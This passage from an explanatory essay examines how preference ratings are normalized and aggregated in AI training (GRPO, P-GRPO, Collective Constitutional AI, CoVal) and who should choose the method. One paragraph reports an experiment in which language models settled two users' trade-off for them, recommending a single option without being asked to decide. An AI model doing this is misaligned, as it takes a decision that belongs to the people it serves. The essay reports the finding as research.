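Whatever weights an analyst chooses, a later stage of training may change them. Group-relative policy optimization, or GRPO, is a widely used training algorithm. The language model writes several responses to one prompt, a reward model scores them, and the algorithm turns each reward R into an advantage:

advantage = (R − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

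"Group" here means the set of responses, not a group of people. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

The formula keeps the order of the responses to a prompt but discards how much the prompt matters. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two responses, only the sign of the difference between their rewards remains. In the earlier example of the nurse, normalizing all the ratings together gave a gap of 1.96 between the answers about drug doses and 0.04 between the poems. If a reward model learned exactly these values, GRPO would turn both gaps into advantages of 1 and −1, and the poems would influence training as much as the answers about doses. Anyone who has strong preferences on only a few prompts therefore loses influence.

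The same paper found that, with a reward for varied answers, dividing by the standard deviation shifted the final balance between two answers by up to 0.19. Trained models with nine billion parameters ended up within 0.01 of the predicted balance. On survey questions about global opinions, the division made no clear difference with two responses per prompt and slightly worsened the results with four. The paper's experiments therefore leave it out.

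When several reward functions feed into training, the order of operations matters too. GRPO adds the rewards and then standardizes the sum. *GDPO* (2026) standardizes each reward first, adds the results, and rescales the total. Its authors designed it for different kinds of reward, but the arithmetic also applies to different people. If Ana, Ben and Chen's ratings served as three reward functions, the two methods would train the model in nearly opposite directions:

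| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standardize the sum (GRPO) | 1.00 | 0.95 | −0.66 | −1.29 |
| Standardize each person, then add (GDPO, before the final rescaling) | −2.07 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

GRPO, in the first row, inherits the weights of the raw sum and rewards A most. GDPO, in the second row, standardizes one prompt at a time and discourages A most.

Rewards on a larger scale also contribute most to the divisor. In an example from *CorrGRPO* (2026), one of three rewards has a variance of 14.17, which is 91% of the variance of their sum (15.55), so it largely determines how much GRPO shrinks the other two. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) objects that normalizing each reward separately "remains a form of implicit reward weighting" and proposes combining policies instead of rewards.

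### Normalizing by preference group

*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, by Wang, Peters and colleagues at Apple (2026), changes what GRPO compares each reward with. The new version, P-GRPO, sorts users into groups with similar preferences, then keeps a running mean and standard deviation of all the rewards each group has produced during training. It uses these instead of the statistics for the current set of responses.

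Suppose a preference group is hard to please, with an average reward of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The model writes four responses for one of its members, and they earn 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. GRPO gives the first three an advantage of −0.58 and the last 1.73, although all four are much better than this group usually gets. P-GRPO gives 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.5. Wang and colleagues show how the two are related:

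P-GRPO advantage = (SD of the set / SD of the preference group) × GRPO advantage + (mean of the set − mean of the preference group) / SD of the preference group

The last term is the same for all four responses. Adding the same amount to every advantage can make training steadier, but it has little effect on the average direction, because a model can't make all possible responses more likely at once. Changing the divisor has a more lasting effect. GRPO uses a separate divisor for each prompt, while P-GRPO uses one for all of a preference group's prompts, so under P-GRPO the group's strong preferences count for more than its weak ones. In the terms used earlier for sets of options, GRPO is a narrow method and P-GRPO is a broad one.

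In the main test, a language model was given a list of films and had to pick the one a user watched next. The data came from 6,000 users of the film site MovieLens, whom the team sorted into clusters.

| Method | Accuracy | Gap between best- and worst-served clusters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
| Standardizing by cluster within each batch | 73.7% | 11.2 points |
| Variational preference learning (infers preferences with a separate model) | 75.3% | 23.2 points |
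| P-GRPO | 75.7% | 11.3 points |

Only P-GRPO's improvement over GRPO was statistically significant. A separate test with four candidates showed a smaller gain, from 63.8% to 65.8%. The advantage disappeared when the team assigned users to clusters at random, so it depends on grouping users who share preferences.

P-GRPO mainly improved accuracy. The gap between clusters shrank by only about one percentage point, and standardizing within each batch did slightly better on that measure. The rewards depended mainly on whether the model picked the right film, so differences in how people use a rating slider could not affect them. The experiment shows that a stable divisor for each group can help a model learn, but it doesn't test whether the method treats cautious and expressive raters fairly. P-GRPO also can't solve the identification problem. If the model always serves a preference group badly,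 that group's average reward is low, and the algorithm treats the low average as normal.

### Aggregating policies instead of ratings

Alamdari and colleagues avoid choosing a scale for each person's rewards by comparing whole policies. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation. The points for all possible policies fill a solid shape, and a person's score for a policy is the fraction of the shape's volume made up of policies that person likes less. Multiplying all of someone's rewards by ten, or adding 50 to each, doesn't change these fractions.

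With one prompt and four responses, a policy is just a set of four probabilities, and the shape is a tetrahedron whose corners are the policies that always give the same response. The running example then yields these scores:

| | Always A | Always B | Always C | Always D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.97 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Ben and Chen (each) | 0 | 0.40 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.77 | 2.02 | 2.00 |

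Alamdari and colleagues' version of the Borda count adds up the fractions. Among the four corners, C wins, whereas D won the ordinary count. A mixture that gives C about 73% of the time and B the rest does slightly better, with a total of 2.03. Unlike ordinary ranks, the fractions reflect the relative sizes of a person's gaps. C scores only 0.07 for Ana because she likes it much less than A or B, so most mixtures suit her better.

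Alamdari and colleagues adapt other voting rules in the same way. Under approval voting, each person approves a fixed fraction of the volume. The proportional veto core lets a coalition of, say, 60% of the people rule out a policy if they all prefer the same 40% of the volume to it. The goal of quantile fairness is a policy that ranks as high as possible for the person who ranks it lowest, and this rule scored best on fairness in their simulations. The team proves that approval and Borda are hard to compute, but solvers for mixed-integer programs can handle problems of moderate size.

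The method's result doesn't depend on scale, but it still depends on which responses are available. If the developer adds an exact copy of A, the shape gains a dimension, and policies that Ben and Chen dislike take up more of it. B's total rises to 2.32 and C's falls to 2.01, so B now beats C even though no opinion has changed.

Language models pose a further difficulty because they can give an enormous number of responses to any prompt. Nearly all policies drawn at random from such a large space would have about the same value to a given person. Any policy somewhat better than average would therefore outrank almost all of them, and the fraction of policies outranked would barely distinguish a good model from a mediocre one.

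## Who should choose the normalization method

For now, whoever runs the exercise usually chooses the normalization method. Published accounts of public-input projects at Anthropic and OpenAI show how they make that choice.

### Who chooses now

For *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024), a team from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,002 American adults which principles a chatbot should follow. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's statements, casting about 34 votes each, and a clustering algorithm sorted them into two opinion groups by their votes. For each statement, the team multiplied the share of one group that agreed by the share of the other that agreed. They kept the statements with the highest products until they had 95 distinct ideas, then trained a model on the resulting principles.

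Multiplying the shares protects a small opinion group from a large one by giving each member of the small group more influence. If 98% of a 700-member group and 70% of a 300-member group agree with a statement, the product is 0.69, which misses the effective cutoff of 0.723. A statement that 86% of each group supports scores 0.74 and gets onto the list, although fewer people support it overall (86%, against 89.6%). Huang and colleagues correctly note that every participant had an equal ability to express views and vote, but participants did not have equal influence on the list.

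The team chose 95 ideas because Anthropic's existing list of principles contained 95, which made the two models easier to compare. They describe alternatives, such as a different cutoff or giving more popular principles more weight in training, but didn't train models on them. They acknowledge that these choices introduce "researcher degrees of freedom" and leave testing their effect to future work. They also published the votes and the code, so anyone can rerun the selection with another rule.

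In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts. A reasoning model ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Where they disagreed, researchers and a reasoning model drafted changes to the Model Spec. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside. The announcement compares ways of drafting changes but not ways of combining rankings. It also doesn't specify whether the 80% is an average over people or over rankings. An average over rankings would give more weight to people who reviewed more prompts.

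OpenAI's next report on these participants, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), is more explicit. Participants rated criteria for a good response from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). They could also write their own criteria, which nobody else rated. Each criterion's weight in the final score is its mean rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. The mean uses raw ratings, so a participant who gives tens moves it twice as far as one who gives fives.

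The fourth root is meant to give widely rated criteria more weight, with diminishing returns, but it also favours people who write their own criteria. If 16 people each rate a shared criterion 10, it gets a weight of 20, or 1.25 per person. If one participant writes a criterion and is the only one to rate it, also giving it 10, it gets a weight of 10. That participant has eight times the influence of each person who rated the shared criterion.

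Hitzig and colleagues checked the scores against a crowd ranking, which they made by averaging the position each response received. This gives the same order as the Borda count. Strength of feeling therefore affects the scores but not the crowd ranking.

| Exercise | What participants supplied | Combining rule | Alternatives reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Collective Constitutional AI* | Votes on statements | Product of the two groups' agreement rates | Described but not run |
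| *Collective alignment* | Rankings of responses | Average agreement with a model's ranking, then internal review | None for combining rankings |
| *CoVal* | Ratings of criteria | Raw mean times the fourth root of the number of raters | A full and a condensed set of criteria, but no rescaled ratings |

In all three cases, the project teams chose the rule. Hitzig and colleagues say that there is no single correct way to aggregate preferences, and they released the raw data partly so that others could try different methods.

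Language models also choose aggregation rules, often without anyone asking them to. In *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, Du (2026) gave three models two users' ratings of five options and asked for a joint recommendation. The main test used 1,200 cases in which adding the ratings favoured one option and maximizing the lower of the two ratings favoured another. When nobody had said who should settle the trade-off, the models recommended a single option 93% to 98% of the time. When the users kept that decision for themselves, the models almost never did, and instead explained which rule led to which option and asked the users to choose.

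Half of those cases came from real film ratings, which Du left on their original scale. People who used more of the five-star range therefore had more influence on the sum. By leaving the scale unchanged, Du had already made a normalization choice before the models faced theirs.

### A technical question and a political one

Statisticians know how to estimate measurement error, so there is good reason to let them choose the normalization method when its purpose is to correct that error. But when normalization distributes influence, whoever chooses the method needs the kind of authority people expect of someone who sets a voting rule. Of the three purposes of normalization that MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord distinguish, only making a claim of fact is a matter for statistical expertise.

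Dividing ratings by their standard deviation can both correct for how people use the slider and change how much each person's judgment counts. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chen also rate a few reference responses, and a statistician concludes that one of Ben's or Chen's slider points means as much as four of Ana's. (This requires assuming that the three feel much the same about the reference responses, since ratings alone can't separate habits from opinions.) Correcting for this difference gives Ben and Chen each four times Ana's weight, and the winner changes from A to B.

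Standardization gives them 10.7 times Ana's weight, and C wins. A factor of 4 corrects a measurement. The remaining factor of 2.7 treats their opinions as equal in strength to Ana's, although they are milder according to the statistician's own evidence. That may be fair, but further study of sliders can't show that it is.

One way to separate the two questions is to ask what would settle a disagreement. If two analysts disagree about how much a participant's ratings vary from day to day, they can ask the participant to rate the same responses again. If they agree about all such facts and still disagree about the weights, their disagreement is political. Halpern and colleagues make a related point about reward models. Treating participants as interchangeable, noisy observers of one truth is reasonable when they mostly agree, but when they hold different values, the same calculation determines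 whose values prevail.

### Analysts and developers

The case for the analyst is strongest on the measurement side. Analysts can detect inattentive participants and notice when a formula breaks down on nearly flat ratings. They can also test how well each method copes with a change of participants. Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, turn that test into a procedure:

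1. Split the participants at random into two groups.
2. Apply each candidate rule to both groups separately, and count how many pairs of options the two resulting rankings put in different orders. A tie counts as half a disagreement.
3. Repeat for many random splits, and choose the rule with the least disagreement on average.

In experiments where the data came from a true ranking plus noise, the procedure picked the rule best suited to recovering that ranking. The procedure also makes it harder for a powerful person to change the rule for their own benefit, because they would have to explain why they rejected the more consistent rule.

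Choosing the normalization method that most consistently picks the same winner across random splits of the raters isn't neutral about whose preferences count. Suppose two people out of 100 rate A 100 points above D, and the other 98 rate D one point above A. The raw sum elects A by 102 points. In about half of all random splits into two groups, the two people land in the same group, so that group elects A and the other elects D. Min-max rescaling elects D in essentially every group, so the procedure selects min-max. If the two people really do have a hundred times as much at stake, the procedure has rejected the raw sum for reflecting those stakes.

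Someone also has to decide which rules to compare. A rule that always returned the same ranking would be perfectly consistent, so Berker and colleagues consider only rules that treat all options alike and all participants alike. An analyst can justify excluding a rule that ignores the data, but it takes more than statistical expertise to justify excluding one that, for example, gives patients more weight than other people.

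AI developers have a claim to choose the method because they have to answer for what the model does. They also know things that participants don't. For example, OpenAI's reviewers considered whether a permissive rule might enable mass manipulation, which people comparing four responses to one prompt are unlikely to think about.

The main objection to letting developers choose is that they have an interest in the result. In the running example, each of the four responses wins under some respectable rule, so a developer can choose a rule that elects the one it prefers. Even a team acting in good faith may stop looking for problems once a method gives a result it finds sensible. The developer also influences the result earlier, by recruiting the participants and picking the prompts. *Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI with people's aspirations and not their flaws, observes that "aligned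 to aggregate preference" in practice means aligned to whichever preferences happened to be sampled within the annotation budget.

OpenAI and Anthropic both accept that developers alone shouldn't decide how AI behaves. OpenAI opens its announcement by saying that "no single person or institution" should define ideal behaviour for everyone. In Anthropic's summary of *Collective Constitutional AI*, the organizers note that a small number of developers set most of the values in today's AI systems. A developer that collects public input for this reason takes back some of the control it gave the public if it picks the weights after seeing the ratings. If it has a good safety reason to reject D, it can still overrule the participants and explain why, which is more honest than choosing a rule because it makes D lose.

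### Participants and the regress

Participants have the most obvious claim to choose, because the weights apply to them. Some also argue that letting them choose would lead to better decisions. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) considers two arguments for public control over alignment in general. One is that AI will serve people better if those it affects have a say. The other relies on Condorcet's jury theorem, which concerns votes on questions with a right answer. If 1,001 people vote independently and each has a 55% chance of being right, the majority is right more than 99.9% of the time. According to the paper, defenders of either argument must also show why experts couldn't achieve the same benefits.

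The jury theorem gives little support to a vote on normalization. Most participants have no special knowledge of how much noise the ratings contain, and when each is right less than half the time, a larger majority is more likely to be wrong. The question of how much influence each person should have may have no right answer. Fairness is a better argument for a vote, because participants who will lose influence under a rule should have some say in whether to adopt it.

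If people vote on which normalization method to use, they must first settle how to count that vote, and the same question comes up again at every level. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock raised this problem in 1962 in connection with constitutions.

Barbera and Jackson (2000), in *Choosing How to Choose*, look for a way to stop the regress. In their model, a society repeatedly votes on whether to change the status quo, and a voting rule is the number of votes, s, needed for a change. People differ in how often they expect to want change, so they prefer different values of s. A rule is self-stable if, for every alternative rule, fewer than s people prefer the alternative, so a vote held under the existing rule would not replace it.

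California's rules for school bonds failed this kind of test. Until 2000, school bonds needed a two-thirds majority, but a simple majority could change that requirement. Proposition 39 lowered it to 55% and passed with 53.4% of the vote, which would not have been enough to pass a school bond under either threshold.

Barbera and Jackson prove that some societies have no self-stable rule if they use one threshold for everything. If a constitution can set a separate threshold for changing the rules, a self-stable combination always exists. One common combination is a simple majority for ordinary decisions and a large enough supermajority for amendments, though two-thirds is not always enough.

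The same test applies to normalization methods. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chen judge each method by the response it elects. If a change needs two votes, Ben and Chen will replace any other method with the Borda count, which elects their favourite, and Ana can't change it back. If a change needs all three votes, the group will keep whichever method it starts with, because Ana disagrees with the other two about every replacement. Which method lasts therefore depends on how many votes a change needs and which method comes first. Barbera and Jackson say they aim to predict which constitutions last, not to judge which are better.

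The economist Semih Koray proposed a more demanding test, which a rule passes if it would choose itself from a list of rules. *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions*, by Koray and Slinko, gives an example of a rule that fails. Two people rank five options in the order a, b, c, d, e, and a third ranks them e, b, c, d, a. The Borda count elects b, with 9 points to a's 8. A dictatorship of the first person would elect a. Two of the three people prefer a to b, so if all three used the Borda count to choose between the two rules, they would choose the dictatorship.

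Koray proved in 2000 that this problem is general. Among rules that treat all options alike and elect any option that everyone ranks first, only dictatorships choose themselves from every possible list of rules, whatever people's preferences. This holds whenever there are at least three options.

In the running example, the opposite happens. If Ana, Ben and Chen give each method the rating they gave the response it elects, their ratings of the four methods match their ratings of the four responses. Each method (the raw sum, min-max, standardization and the Borda count) then elects itself. Since all four pass the test, the test can't help the three participants decide. Koray and Slinko give a similar example with 19 voters and four voting rules.

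Koray and Slinko get around the theorem by limiting the list of rules, for instance to those that never choose an option when everyone prefers another. Under that limit, the only new rule that passes always picks one person's least favourite among the remaining options. Some other limits let more new rules pass. But someone still has to decide which rules go on the list. In practice, the regress stops when people accept a starting procedure, such as a simple majority vote or a decision by someone they trust, without having voted on it.

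### What people think of voting rules

Experiments with ordinary voting rules give some idea of how participants might choose a normalization method. In *How voting rules impact legitimacy*, Hausladen, Hänggli Fricker and Helbing (2024) had 120 people vote by majority rule, a form of approval voting, range voting and a modified Borda count. The votes were about either colours, where nothing was at stake, or COVID-19. For complex decisions, people with well-defined preferences found the richer methods more legitimate than majority voting. Other people did not, so a sophisticated rule may not make a result more acceptable to participants without firm views.

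Familiarity also affects which methods people will accept. In a national survey in the United States, voters preferred ordinary plurality voting to ranked-choice voting, and a long explanation of how ranked votes transfer did not increase support for ranked-choice voting. Persuading people to accept standardized ratings would probably be harder.

People don't choose rules purely out of self-interest. In a laboratory experiment with 252 subjects, those with egalitarian values tended to favour whichever rule had produced fairer payoffs. In *Minority Protection in Voting Mechanisms*, Grüner, Engelmann and colleagues asked people to choose the majority needed to pass a policy before they knew what they would gain or lose from it. On average, people adjusted the threshold to the distribution of gains and losses, which suggests that ordinary people can take intensity into account when they design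 a rule. But none of these experiments covered normalization. Grüner and colleagues also gave their subjects the gains and losses on a common scale, which slider ratings lack.

*WeBuildAI* (Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier project in which people connected with 412 Food Rescue, a food donation service in Pittsburgh, helped design an algorithm for the daily decisions about which organization receives each donation. Each participant built a computer model of their own views, which was then used to vote on their behalf. Participants were confident that the models represented their beliefs, and taking part made them see the procedure as fairer.

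Someone still had to choose weights for the models. The data came from three employees, six donors, eight recipients and six volunteers. If every person has one vote, the recipients hold 35% of the votes and the employees 13%. If each of the four groups has a quarter of the votes, one employee has 2.7 times the influence of one recipient. A group this small can understand and discuss such a choice, which would be much harder for a thousand strangers online, though a smaller panel drawn from them by lot could manage it.

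### Independent bodies and public authorities

An independent body could employ statisticians, hear from participants and choose a method without knowing which model behaviour the developer prefers. Similarly, Parliament sets the criteria for British constituencies, but independent commissions draw the boundaries, because politicians would be tempted to draw them to their own advantage.

But independence from the developer doesn't by itself give a body the right to decide how much each person's opinion counts. If the developer appoints and pays its members, they may hesitate to challenge it. The boundary commissions have authority because an elected parliament gave them a task and published the criteria. A panel of respected academics with no such mandate would be applying its own view of fairness.

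A public authority, such as a legislature or a regulator, can supply that mandate, and voters can remove the politicians responsible. But *Position* points out that majorities have often endorsed discriminatory norms, so a legitimate process doesn't guarantee a good result. Governments also have an interest in how chatbots discuss politics, perhaps a stronger one than developers have. And a national authority represents only part of the public concerned. No single legislature represents all of PRISM's international participants, for example.

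A legislature would be badly placed to choose between min-max and standardization for a particular dataset, but it could, for example, require developers who advertise public input to disclose how they weighted it. In the most defensible arrangement, people with a mandate from participants or the public decide what equal say should mean and when it should matter that some people have more at stake. Analysts then find the method that best carries out that decision, and the developer keeps a safety veto that it must use openly and explain.

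### Limiting discretion

Some procedures make it harder for whoever chooses the normalization method to pick one because of the result it gives. The simplest is to commit to a method before collecting any ratings. A developer that has seen pilot data or knows how different groups use sliders can still guess which method will favor the result it wants, so the commitment should come before the pilot. The commitment also needs to cover awkward cases, such as flat ratings and repeated responses. Otherwise the analyst can regain discretion by making exceptions.

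A second safeguard is for participants to choose the method before they know how they will use the slider. Someone who might turn out to be cautious, like Ben, has a reason to prefer rescaling, which protects them from being outweighed. But someone who doesn't yet know how much they will care about the questions has a reason to keep raw ratings, in case they care a lot.

Someone who doesn't know who they will be is impartial, but they still need a way to compare one person's satisfaction with another's. If they have an equal chance of being Ana, Ben or Chen, and slider points measure real satisfaction, they should want A, which has an average rating of 66.7, against 66.0 for B. If everyone's best and worst responses matter equally instead, they should want B, which then averages 0.69, against 0.33 for A.

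A developer can also publish the result under every method. For the running example, that gives:

| Method | Order, best to worst |
|---|---|
| Raw sum | A, B, C, D |
| Min-max | B, C, D, A |
| Standardization | C, B, D, A |
| Borda count | D, C, B, A |

Readers can see from the table that the participants have not clearly endorsed any response and that the choice of method decided the winner. Publishing the weights behind each result would help more, because readers could then ask which weights are reasonable. But the developer still can't tell from the table which response to train the model to give. The developer could also influence readers by leaving out some methods, since far more than four are possible.

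Another cautious policy is to act only where the methods agree, but here that would stop the developer from acting at all. The raw sum and the Borda count rank the responses in opposite orders, so the four methods don't all agree on any pair. If the developer dropped the raw sum, the other three would agree that A is worst. If it dropped the Borda count instead, the other three would agree that D is worse than both B and C. The apparent consensus depends on which methods are on the list, much as it does in Berker and colleagues' procedure.

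Doing nothing isn't neutral either, because the model keeps giving the same response as before, and the developer chose that starting point. The policy works better for excluding very bad responses. All four methods ranked E, the gibberish response, last. For the other responses, the developer could consult the participants again, as the models in Du's experiment consulted users who had kept the decision for themselves.

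It is only fair to tell participants how their ratings will count, especially under the raw sum, where cautious people lose influence without knowing it. But knowing the method also changes how people rate, and a single participant can change the winner under any of the four methods. Under the raw sum, Ben can do this honestly, just by using the whole slider. If Chen did the same, the totals would be exactly 100 times the min-max totals, so a well-informed group of honest participants would normalize its own ratings. Under the other three methods, Ben or Ana would have to misstate an opinion, and could be confident of gaining by it only if they knew roughly how the others had rated. Participants rarely know that, so a developer can explain the method in advance at little risk, as long as it keeps the ratings private until everyone has finished.

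### Is aggregation the wrong goal?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) disputes the assumption behind all of this, that developers should combine people's preferences at all. It argues that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, so a rating records the outcome of someone's thinking without the reasons behind it. The sum of many ratings may therefore fail to track welfare, or what people could accept as legitimate. The sum also treats different kinds of judgment as the same. One participant may give a response a low rating because it breaks a norm of honesty, and another because it is dull.

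Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each AI system with standards that suit its role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant. All the relevant stakeholders would negotiate and agree on these standards. Different systems could follow different standards, so no single formula would have to weigh everyone's preferences about everything.

The criticism of ratings is largely right, and a developer can respond by asking whether a response is accurate, or whether it treats both sides fairly, instead of how good it is overall. Participants will disagree less about these questions, so the choice of weights will affect the result less. A standard can also rule out some responses before anyone counts ratings, so a defamatory answer would be excluded even if a majority enjoyed it.

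Stakeholders will disagree about standards too, so someone still has to combine their opinions. Requiring everyone to agree before a standard changes gives a veto to anyone who likes the current one, while accepting less than full agreement requires a rule for how much is enough. Collective Constitutional AI asked people about principles rather than responses, and its organizers still had to choose a formula and a cutoff. They then left the model to resolve conflicts between the principles, so participants couldn't see one of the hardest parts of the aggregation.

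Votes on principles can even contradict each other. Suppose three people consider whether a chatbot should stay neutral when a user asks about a tax proposal:

| | Should it stay neutral on contested questions? | Is this question contested? | Should it stay neutral here? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second person | Yes | No | No |
| Third person | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

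Each person's answers are consistent, but a majority accepts the principle, a majority accepts that it applies, and a majority rejects the conclusion. Someone has to decide whether the votes on the principle or the votes on the case take priority. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes training on a written list of principles as a move from combining preferences to combining judgments, where a central difficulty is keeping the results consistent. Here, the chatbot stays neutral if the developer counts votes on the first two questions and takes a position if the developer counts votes on the third.
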